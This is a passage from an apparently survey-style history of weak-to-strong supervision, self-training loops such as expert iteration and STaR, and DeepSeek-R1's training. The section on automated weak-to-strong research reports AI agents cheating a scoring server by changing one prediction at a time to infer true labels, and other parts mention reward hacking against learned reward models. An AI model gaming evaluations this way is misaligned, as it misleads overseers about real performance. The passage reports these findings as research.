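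Research on critics and self-correction clearly drew on OpenAI's work on process supervision. Gao and colleagues took part of their critique data from PRM800K, and Kumar and colleagues trained and tested SCoRe on the split of MATH problems that OpenAI had made for *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

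## Weak supervisors and easy examples used to train stronger models

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people judge a strong model's work better. OpenAI's superalignment team also studied what happens if the supervisor stays weak. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. They had no system whose work was beyond human judgement, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the future system.

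### A small model teaching a large one

The experiment has three steps, which later studies such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also follow:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
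3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which equals

(weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on true labels and 84% when trained on the small model's labels. Training on the small model's labels then recovers 24 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 80% of the gap. If the large model had scored only 60%, it would have recovered none of the gap.

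Training rewards the student for agreeing with the labels, so it could learn to make the supervisor's mistakes and recover nothing. But a large model has already learned a great deal from text, and it may be able to tell a positive film review from a negative one before anyone trains it to. In that case the labels only need to indicate which task it should do. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

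The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Results varied a lot by task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | More than 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
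| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, ignoring the preferences |

The confidence loss is an extra term in the training objective. Suppose the student is 90% sure that a review is positive, but the weak label is negative. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards "negative". The extra term pushes it to become surer of its own prediction, so it can keep a well-founded answer that the label contradicts. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor then performed close to GPT-3.5 level. The term slightly hurt students that were not much larger than their supervisors.

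Passing labels up through two intermediate models helped in chess, made little difference on the language tasks and did nothing for preference prediction. Preference prediction matters most for oversight because developers train chatbots with reward models that do this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings may scale poorly to systems more capable than people. On preference prediction, extra training on the conversations raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best moment raised it to 30 to 40%, but they found that moment using true labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have. They did not train a chatbot against any of these reward models, so they could not tell whether the models would remain reliable once a generator began to exploit their errors.

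Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. The large models had read text by people who could already do most of the test tasks, but no text would contain knowledge beyond human level. Future systems may also imitate people much better than GPT-4 imitates a smaller model, which would make human mistakes easier to copy.

### Measuring from the untrained student

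The top of the scale in this experiment is the score from ordinary training on true labels, so a developer who has those labels gains nothing from even a perfect result. The bottom of the scale, the small supervisor's own score, can also mislead, because a large model often beats the supervisor before any training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) made this point about the concurrent OpenAI experiment in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, and measured improvement over the untrained model instead.

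The measured benefit of weak supervision can depend heavily on the baseline. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report in *Trust Functions* that OLMo2-13B, an open model, answers 73.8% of a mix of science and common-sense questions correctly without fine-tuning. Its supervisor, a model with 1 billion parameters, scores 43.1%. Fine-tuning the large model on the supervisor's labels raises its score to 74.7%, and fine-tuning it on true labels raises it to 81.2%. By OpenAI's formula, which measures from the supervisor's score, the student recovered 83% of the gap. Measured from the student's score before fine-tuning, the supervisor's labels added only 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points, or 12%.

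### Easy problems with reliable labels

A supervisor who can't label hard problems reliably can give good labels on easy ones and hope that the training carries over. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Hase and colleagues tested it by giving Llama-2-70B, an open model, either easy or hard examples and then asking it only hard questions. They divided the improvement from easy examples by the improvement from hard ones, and the result was usually between 70% and 100%. On science questions, ten high-school examples in the prompt helped with college questions as much as ten college examples did.

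Easy examples could even work better than hard ones. If a hard example cost twice as much to label as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy examples gave better results more often than not. The same was true on the science questions if people mislabelled 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones. But training on eighth-grade questions recovered only 74% of the possible gain on college questions, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

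Ten high-school questions are not enough to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, though they could not rule out that it had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues trained generators and reward models on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark and tested them on all five levels. Like Leike and colleagues in 2018, they reasoned that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, so a verifier such as a reward model might handle harder problems better than a generator would. Most of the reward models scored reasoning steps. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter generator further by reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score its work on hard problems that had no answer key.

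| Training of the generator | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitating solutions to levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Same, then rewards for right answers on levels 1–3 | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Same, then reward model on all levels, with answer checks on levels 1–3 | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The team emphasised that 34.0% beat the 33.0% scored by the best earlier model trained on all levels, a difference of five problems in 500. The earlier model was the Mistral generator that the Math-Shepherd team had trained with step rewards, so the two systems started from different base models.

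Reinforcement learning helped little on hard problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, and that the model solved 39 of them before this training and 42 after. Nearly all the improvement was on the kind of problems people had labelled. Another training method reached the same 34.0% using only easy questions, and adding the hard ones lowered its score to 29.2%.

The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished answers. Using its scores to weight the votes of many sampled solutions gave a larger advantage over plain majority voting on hard problems than on easy ones. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5%, while the best plain vote by a generator of that size trained on easy problems reached 46.0% with 256 solutions. In programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems raised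 the share of problems fully solved from 6.2% with one attempt to 13.0% with the best of 16. Sun and colleagues had a grant from OpenAI's superalignment programme, so oversight money paid for a verifier that improved scores. A developer could have done the same by applying Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifier to harder problems than it had trained on.

### Weak supervision as a way to raise scores

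Other groups took up the weak-to-strong setting mainly to improve reasoning. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, found that plain fine-tuning on a weak model's solutions worked poorly in mathematics. On MATH, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 10.0% after learning from Gemma-2B, which scored 11.6%. The confidence loss could not help because it needs a fixed set of possible labels, which written solutions don't have.

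The method first fine-tunes the large model only on problems where both models reach the same final answer. The large model then solves each problem several times. If most of its attempts agree on an answer that differs from the small model's, it is trained to prefer its own solution. For example, it learns to avoid errors typical of Gemma, such as reading "five more than twice as many" as "five more".

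On GSM8K, with Gemma-2B as the supervisor, the scores were:

| Model and method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 25.2% |
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of Gemma's solutions | 29.0% |
| Llama 2 with four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt | 56.5% |
| Llama 2 after both stages of the method | 64.5% |

Prompting alone could achieve most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning, reaching 64.1% with a better choice of four examples. With the newer 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompting already brought out most of the model's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and fine-tuning did little or made it worse. On OlympicArena, a much harder test, the paper's method raised the model's score to 15.7% (49 of 313 correct), compared with 12.5% (39 correct) for plain fine-tuning on weak solutions.

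On the hardest MATH problems, the method did better than fine-tuning on correct solutions. However, the fine-tuned model was trained only to imitate them, while the method's model also learned from pairs of better and worse solutions. A fair comparison would have used a model trained on such pairs with true labels.

*Trust Functions* has the strongest results compared with training on true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether its answer was right, and kept only the answers the network rated most likely to be right. For the science and common-sense questions, they trained the network on a different benchmark from the ones it filtered. In five of eight model pairings, the student did as well as one trained on the same number of true labels, within statistical error, and in one it did better.

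The student's advantage was clearer in chess. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered weak labels, and 39.9% after training on an equal number of true labels. When each student became the teacher of the next larger one, the final model reached 48.2%. But the filter also determined which puzzles the student trained on. When the researchers used true labels for the same puzzles, the student scored 43.6%, almost as much as with the weak labels. So most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, which a developer with true labels could copy. A little came from the labels themselves, because some moves the dataset marked wrong were stronger than its official answers, according to the chess program Stockfish.

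Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter needs some labelled data. In chess, they used labelled puzzles from the same collection. In mathematics, they trained the filter on MATH and used it on harder problems. A student model that initially scored 10.9% on AIME questions reached 19.6% with unfiltered weak labels, 22.0% with filtered weak labels and 22.9% with true labels.

### Copying what changed in the small model

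A small model can also guide a large one if the guidance comes only from how training changed the small model's word probabilities. This change is measured with the same kind of logarithm as the free process rewards described earlier. A word that the large model considers scores 0.69 if training doubled the small model's probability of writing it, and −0.69 if training halved it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used scores from small models to steer a large model as it wrote, without changing the large model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, this raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%. The small models won only about 10% of the time.

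Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used the same kind of score as a training reward to save computation. Reinforcement learning on a large model takes a lot of computation because the model must write many solutions, so they ran it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and transferred the resulting change to the large one. The large model writes its own solutions, receives the score as a reward for each word, and is penalized for drifting too far from where it started.

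One student was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, while the small teacher scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%. Transferring only the change that reinforcement learning had made in the teacher raised the student's score from 56.7% to 63.1%.

For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, training the small model and transferring its changes also did better than training the 7-billion-parameter model directly. On 32 graphics processors, the direct run took about 320 hours and the small model's run took 160. The transfer took about four more hours on eight processors. This is the clearest case of a weak supervisor beating ordinary training, but the advantage is in computing time. The small model had learned from checked final answers, so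 the training signal still came from true labels. Feng and colleagues add that the transfer can fail when the small model's changes have little relevance to the text the large model writes.

### AI agents searching for better methods

In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on the weak-to-strong problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the work. The team, which included Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner from the OpenAI study, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum, a place to run experiments and a server that scored their attempts. The agents had to use Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base at judging which of two chatbot replies people preferred. OpenAI had recovered about 10% of the performance gap on this kind of task.

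Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 93%, partly rewards the model for consistency. If the model gives an 80% chance that the first reply is better, it should give 20% when the two replies swap places, and checking this requires no labels.

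The 97% probably overstates what the agents found. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set worked partly as a tuning set. They also cheated in ways the researchers had not expected, such as changing one prediction at a time and using the change in score to infer the true label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. The best method then recovered 94% on a mathematics task and 47% on a programming task. The next best recovered 75% in mathematics and lowered performance in programming.

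The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, but the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, while the technical report says it had recovered 78% in the original test. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out enough of Sonnet 4's own judgement for the method to use. The agents' success therefore shows more about automating research that has a clear score than about improving production models.

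### Older methods of learning from a model's labels

Training one model on another's labels is much older than this work. In pseudo-labelling, a model labels new examples and developers train on those labels as if they were true. Self-training is the case where the model learns from its own labels. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually so that a small model can do a large one's job. These methods were meant to save labels or computing power, and they were useful without any theory of oversight.

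Burns and colleagues describe their confidence loss as closely related to a technique that Grandvalet and Bengio published in 2004. They also cite work from 2018 and 2020 in which the student was at least as capable as its teacher. Those students started with random parameters and saw some true labels, whereas OpenAI's were pretrained on vast amounts of text and then saw only weak labels. The experiment could therefore test whether a weak supervisor can draw out what a model already knows.

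Distillation needs a stronger teacher, and self-training in mathematics usually needs checked answers. Yang and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong learning needs neither, but their own experiment does use true answers. They split GSM8K's training problems at random into two sets of 7,000, trained the weak model on one set with its true solutions, and gave the strong model the questions from the other. A developer who had the first 7,000 solutions could have trained the strong model on them directly. Because the split was random, that should work about as well as the "ceiling" they were trying to reach.

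Later capability researchers took their question and its name from the OpenAI study, though they drew their methods more from other research. Feng and colleagues cite the study as sharing their goal, but they took the mathematics of their reward from Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method for training models on human preferences.

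## Search and self-training from game programs to language models

A model that learns from its own output needs a way to tell good output from bad. In a board game, the rules provide one by determining who won. Researchers built a training loop for game programs that used this result, and others later applied the loop to formal proofs and then to questions in ordinary language. They were trying to build stronger players and better problem solvers, not to improve oversight.

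### Expert iteration in board games

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the loop expert iteration. They used it to train a program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones. The loop pairs a fast player with a slow one. The fast one, called the apprentice, is a neural network that looks at a position and immediately gives each move a probability. The slow one, called the expert, is a Monte Carlo tree search that plays out thousands of continuations and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. Each round has four steps:

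1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert searches for the best move in each position.
3. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The improved apprentice guides the expert's search in the next round.

Suppose the expert tries 10,000 continuations from one position, of which 6,000 start with one move, 3,000 with another and 1,000 with a third. The apprentice then trains to give those moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

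The loop improves the network only while the search plays better than the network does. After training on the moves of a plain tree search, the network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games, so it had little left to learn from it. Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search towards promising moves, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but a plain search given twice as many continuations won only 56% of its games against the original. The final program won 59.3% of its games against MoHex, a former champion program, even when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations per move.

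DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by learning from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started the new program from random moves and trained it only on games against itself, using 1,600 search simulations to choose each move. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), DeepMind's AlphaZero used tree search in the same way and reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi.

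### The value network as a learned verifier

AlphaGo Zero's network also gives each position a value, a score from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training reduces the squared error (*z* − *v*)² between the value *v* and the game's result *z*. Yu and colleagues later trained their value models similarly, on final answers in mathematics.

The value network is therefore a learned verifier trained on final results, and AlphaGo had one years before Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that earlier versions of AlphaGo evaluated a position partly by playing fast, random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped these games, which took more computation than the network, and used the network alone.

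AlphaGo Zero still depended on search after training. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, it was slightly weaker than the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

Noam Brown, one of the people behind o1, had worked on poker programs before joining OpenAI and took this as a lesson for language models. In the Sequoia Capital interview about o1, he recalled that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. He arrived at OpenAI wondering how to give a chatbot the same benefit from thinking longer. Tree search was not the obvious way, since it worked in Go but not in poker.

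### From Go to formal proofs

Polu and Sutskever of OpenAI brought the loop to language models in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). They compared proving theorems to playing Go, because in both a computer can determine success automatically and generate new training data. Their system, GPT-f, writes proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which a short program can check every step. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, for example, GPT-f can propose two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is Metamath's definition of 5, so only the first is left to prove. A search keeps a list of open goals and samples 32 possible next steps for each goal it works on.

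Metamath's checker can confirm that a step is valid, but it cannot tell whether an open goal is worth pursuing. Polu and Sutskever trained the model to predict this, using goals that earlier searches had or had not managed to prove. They then searched again with the new predictions, and they noted the similarity to expert iteration. The table gives the share of theorems that their 700-million-parameter model proved in a validation set:

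| What the model trained on | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New proofs only | 42.56% | 42.23% | 43.15% |
| New proofs and predictions about goals | 42.56% | 44.59% | 47.21% |

Nearly all of GPT-f's gain depended on the learned verifier, although the system already had a perfect checker for finished proofs. In a 160-million-parameter model, however, training on new proofs alone gave more than half of the gain. With a larger search, GPT-f proved 56.22% of a separate test set, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. The Metamath community accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs, which were shorter than those in the Metamath library.

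### One round of STaR

Ordinary questions have no program that can check each step, but many have an answer key. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a version of the loop that checks the model's work using only the answer key, and they named expert iteration as an inspiration. The model, prompted with a few worked examples, writes out its reasoning and an answer for every training question. The developers keep the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tune the original model on it, and repeat the process with the improved model. The model and the answer key together serve as the "expert". STaR has no value network, and its search consists of a single attempt at each question.

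The main test was CommonsenseQA, which has 9,741 training questions with five options each. The starting model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, answered 36.6% of a separate set of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. At that rate, the first round would keep about 3,565 pieces of reasoning and discard about 6,176.

Some of the 3,565 would be right by luck. To estimate how many, assume that GPT-J either reasons soundly and gets the answer right, or reasons badly and picks one of the five options at random. An overall accuracy of 36.6% then means that it reasons soundly on about 21% of the questions:

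| | Questions attempted | Right answers, kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 2,021 | 2,021 |
| Bad reasoning | 7,720 | 1,544 |
| All | 9,741 | 3,565 |

The filter raises the share of sound reasoning from 21% to 57%, so the model learns from better material than its own unfiltered output. But 43% of the training examples still contain bad reasoning. The share of bad reasoning could be higher, because simple tricks, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% of answers right on this test. If bad reasoning led to the right answer that often, 74% of the kept reasoning would be bad.

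Later rounds should remove many of the lucky guesses, because a guess has to be lucky again each time, but they do not remove bad reasoning that reliably ends in the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues found many examples of such reasoning. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model correctly answered "increased knowledge", but its reasoning only restated the answer by saying that learning about science would increase knowledge.

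STaR also uses the questions the model got wrong, through a step called rationalization. The model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it, and the developers then train the model on that reasoning with the hint removed. Without this step, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. But the step also encourages reasoning made to fit the answer. In one variant, which also included hints during training, the model was asked where a man might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. It wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which matched the answer key.

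After repeated rounds, GPT-J scored 68.8% on CommonsenseQA without rationalization and 72.5% with it. When trained to answer directly, without reasoning, it scored 60.0%. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, where a lucky right answer is much less likely, the method raised the score only from 3.1% to 10.7%, because the model initially solved so few problems.

The researchers also tried sampling at a higher temperature to get more varied reasoning, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning and made the models worse. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless. The researchers listed filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem for questions that are easy to get right by chance.

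### More solutions, and a use for the wrong ones

Later versions mostly changed how many solutions the developers sampled and which ones they kept. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, described in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), runs a single round but keeps several different correct solutions to each problem, such as one that does a calculation in two steps and another that does it in one.

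In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran several rounds of self-training on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models and called their method ReST-EM. On MATH, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems did not dominate the training data. The largest model's accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points and a smaller one's by 5.9. The largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. In programming, a second round made results worse, probably because the model had overfitted to a small set of problems.

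Singh and colleagues trained one model on human-written solutions to about 5,000 questions and another on correct model-written solutions to the same questions, with one solution per question. The second model did better. They suspected that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. In early tests they also tried rationalization, but left it out because it substantially increased the number of solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

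All of these methods discard wrong solutions, which make up most of the output on hard problems. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used them to train a verifier. In each of three rounds, it sampled 16 solutions per problem and trained the generator on the correct ones, as in STaR. It trained the verifier with Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, treating the correct one as preferred. At test time, the verifier chose the one it ranked highest out of 64 solutions.

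Hosseini and colleagues reported that V-STaR gained 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming over both STaR and a verifier trained on a fixed generator's solutions. V-STaR had an advantage over STaR because it chose among 64 solutions while STaR gave one answer, but it also beat majority voting over 64 solutions. On a set of programming problems, successive versions of the verifier improved results more than successive versions of the generator did.

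They also used the verifier inside the training loop, where it picked the eight best correct solutions out of 64 to train the next generator. This brought no substantial gain on the one programming task they tried. When an answer key or test suite has already removed the wrong answers, a verifier trained on those same labels may add little.

### Where this work met process supervision

By 2022 oversight researchers were already using this loop. In DeepMind's comparison of process and outcome rewards, Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration for every reinforcement learning run, citing AlphaGo Zero and the Hex work. Their version that trained only on final answers was STaR with many samples per problem. They reused samples from earlier rounds, as in GPT-f, only when the model had started from human solutions. A model that had started from just five examples made many reasoning errors in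 its early solutions, and they did not want it to imitate them. Their process-reward version most resembled a game program because it searched at every step.

The oversight researchers also cited STaR as evidence that a model trained only for right answers can reach them through wrong reasoning. Self-training had given them a concrete case in which to study the problem that process supervision was meant to solve.

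The two lines of work also shared people. Sutskever co-wrote both the GPT-f paper and *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Yura Burda and Harri Edwards, who also co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, were among those Polu and Sutskever thanked for inspiring many of the ideas in GPT-f.

Less seems to have passed from oversight research to self-training. STaR and ReST-EM needed only a model and an answer key or a set of tests. V-STaR took its verifier from Cobbe and colleagues, whose stated aim was to improve performance. V-STaR's clearest link to oversight research is its use of Direct Preference Optimization, which grew out of work on training models from human preferences, some of it done by safety researchers.

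### What replaced filtering and imitation

In all these methods, a frozen copy of the model writes a large batch of solutions, and the model then trains on that batch. Standard reinforcement learning updates the model continuously and always samples from the latest version. Singh and colleagues chose the batch approach because continuous sampling takes a lot of compute for very large models.

After o1 and DeepSeek-R1, attention moved to continuous reinforcement learning with rewards based on checking final answers, using algorithms such as GRPO, the one behind R1. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that training only on right answers is the same as giving rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones in REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. With this method, wrong answers have no effect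 on the model, whereas newer algorithms can make them less likely. DeepSeek also tried tree search for R1 but gave it up.

The older approach still performs well in direct comparisons. Havrilla and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with PPO, the usual algorithm for training on learned reward models. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that expert iteration did as well or better in that comparison. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on correct samples was also competitive with GRPO.

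## Reasoning models trained on final answers alone: o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the fullest public account of a reasoning model trained by continuous reinforcement learning on checked answers. The paper describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on checked results, to explore how much reasoning ability reinforcement learning alone could produce. It then added other kinds of training to make R1, the model meant for general use.

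### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage. Its researchers suspected that imitating people would limit what the model tried, partly because written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that went into them.

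The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Two fixed rules, weighted equally, then set the reward. The accuracy rule compared the final answer with the answer key or, for a programming problem, ran the program on test cases. The format rule checked for the markers. Neither rule took the content of the reasoning into account. Some later developers dropped the format rule. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

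At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens and doubled that limit after step 8,200.

### One right answer in four

To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is

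(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then raises or lowers the probability of the answer's tokens in proportion to its advantage.

Suppose that the model writes four answers to a question and one is right. If all four use the markers correctly, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The same calculation gives the other cases:

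| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to penalize |

A right answer counts for more when few other answers to the same question are right. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves such groups out.

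GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Once an answer's probability has risen by more than a set ratio since the model wrote it, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

The older algorithm PPO judges an answer against the predictions of a value model about as large as the generator. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, value models also work poorly for long reasoning, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote near the start. In a test on MATH problems, PPO at its usual setting did much worse than GRPO, but after careful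 tuning it did almost as well, so GRPO's main advantage was that it needed less memory and tuning. Without a value model, R1-Zero's training had no learned verifier.

### Reflection that nobody taught

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model made from the same base, scored 39.2%.

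The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the solution again. DeepSeek had not given it examples of reflection to imitate or rewarded it for reflecting.

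Kumar and colleagues had needed to add an extra reward to stop a model from repeating its first answer. R1-Zero gave only one answer, after reasoning of any length, so it made any revisions before it was scored and was rewarded whenever they led to a right answer.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples and rewarded it for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. A later stage of reinforcement learning used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. The safety model was trained on replies to 106,000 prompts, each reply labeled "safe" or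 "unsafe".

That last stage raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6% but the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. R1's mathematical skill therefore came almost entirely from checked answers and imitating good solutions, while its conversational ability came from the kind of reward model developers had used for years.

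### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek's researchers knew process reward models well and had reported good results with them before the company gave them up for R1. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that, in a test on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, rewarding each step worked better than giving one reward per answer. The R1 paper credits Peiyi Wang, lead author of *Math-Shepherd*, and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for results alone could produce long chains of thought.

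DeepSeek gave these reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. A school word problem falls naturally into lines of working, but a long chain of thought with false starts does not.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. *DeepSeekMath* had put the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%, citing a discussion on the dataset's public code page.
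- The generator learns to exploit a learned reward model. DeepSeek called this inevitable.
- Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

The labels may also suit this kind of reasoning poorly. PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, which makes sense if an error spoils everything after it. But R1-Zero often notices an error and goes back, so a reward model that marks down everything after the first mistake would penalize the self-correction that helps it solve problems.

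DeepSeek said that process reward models were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning they brought too little benefit for the extra computation. It described the work as its own failed attempt and wrote that this "does not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models." The paper gives no scores for the attempt, so outside readers can't tell how far behind the process rewards were or whether better labels would have closed the gap.

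The objection about exploitation applies to every learned reward model, and DeepSeek also excluded those trained on final answers from its reasoning tasks. The length of training probably explains the apparent conflict with DeepMind's 2022 study, in which training against an outcome reward model gave fewer errors than training on the answer check. DeepMind's models went through a handful of rounds, while R1-Zero went through thousands of updates and millions of answers, which would have given it far more chances to find answers that a reward model scored too highly. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had shown the same weakness on a small scale when it had too many solutions to choose from.

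### The failed tree search

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's training loop. It prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps, searched over them with Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model, and trained both the generator and the value model on the answers the search found. Then it repeated the process.

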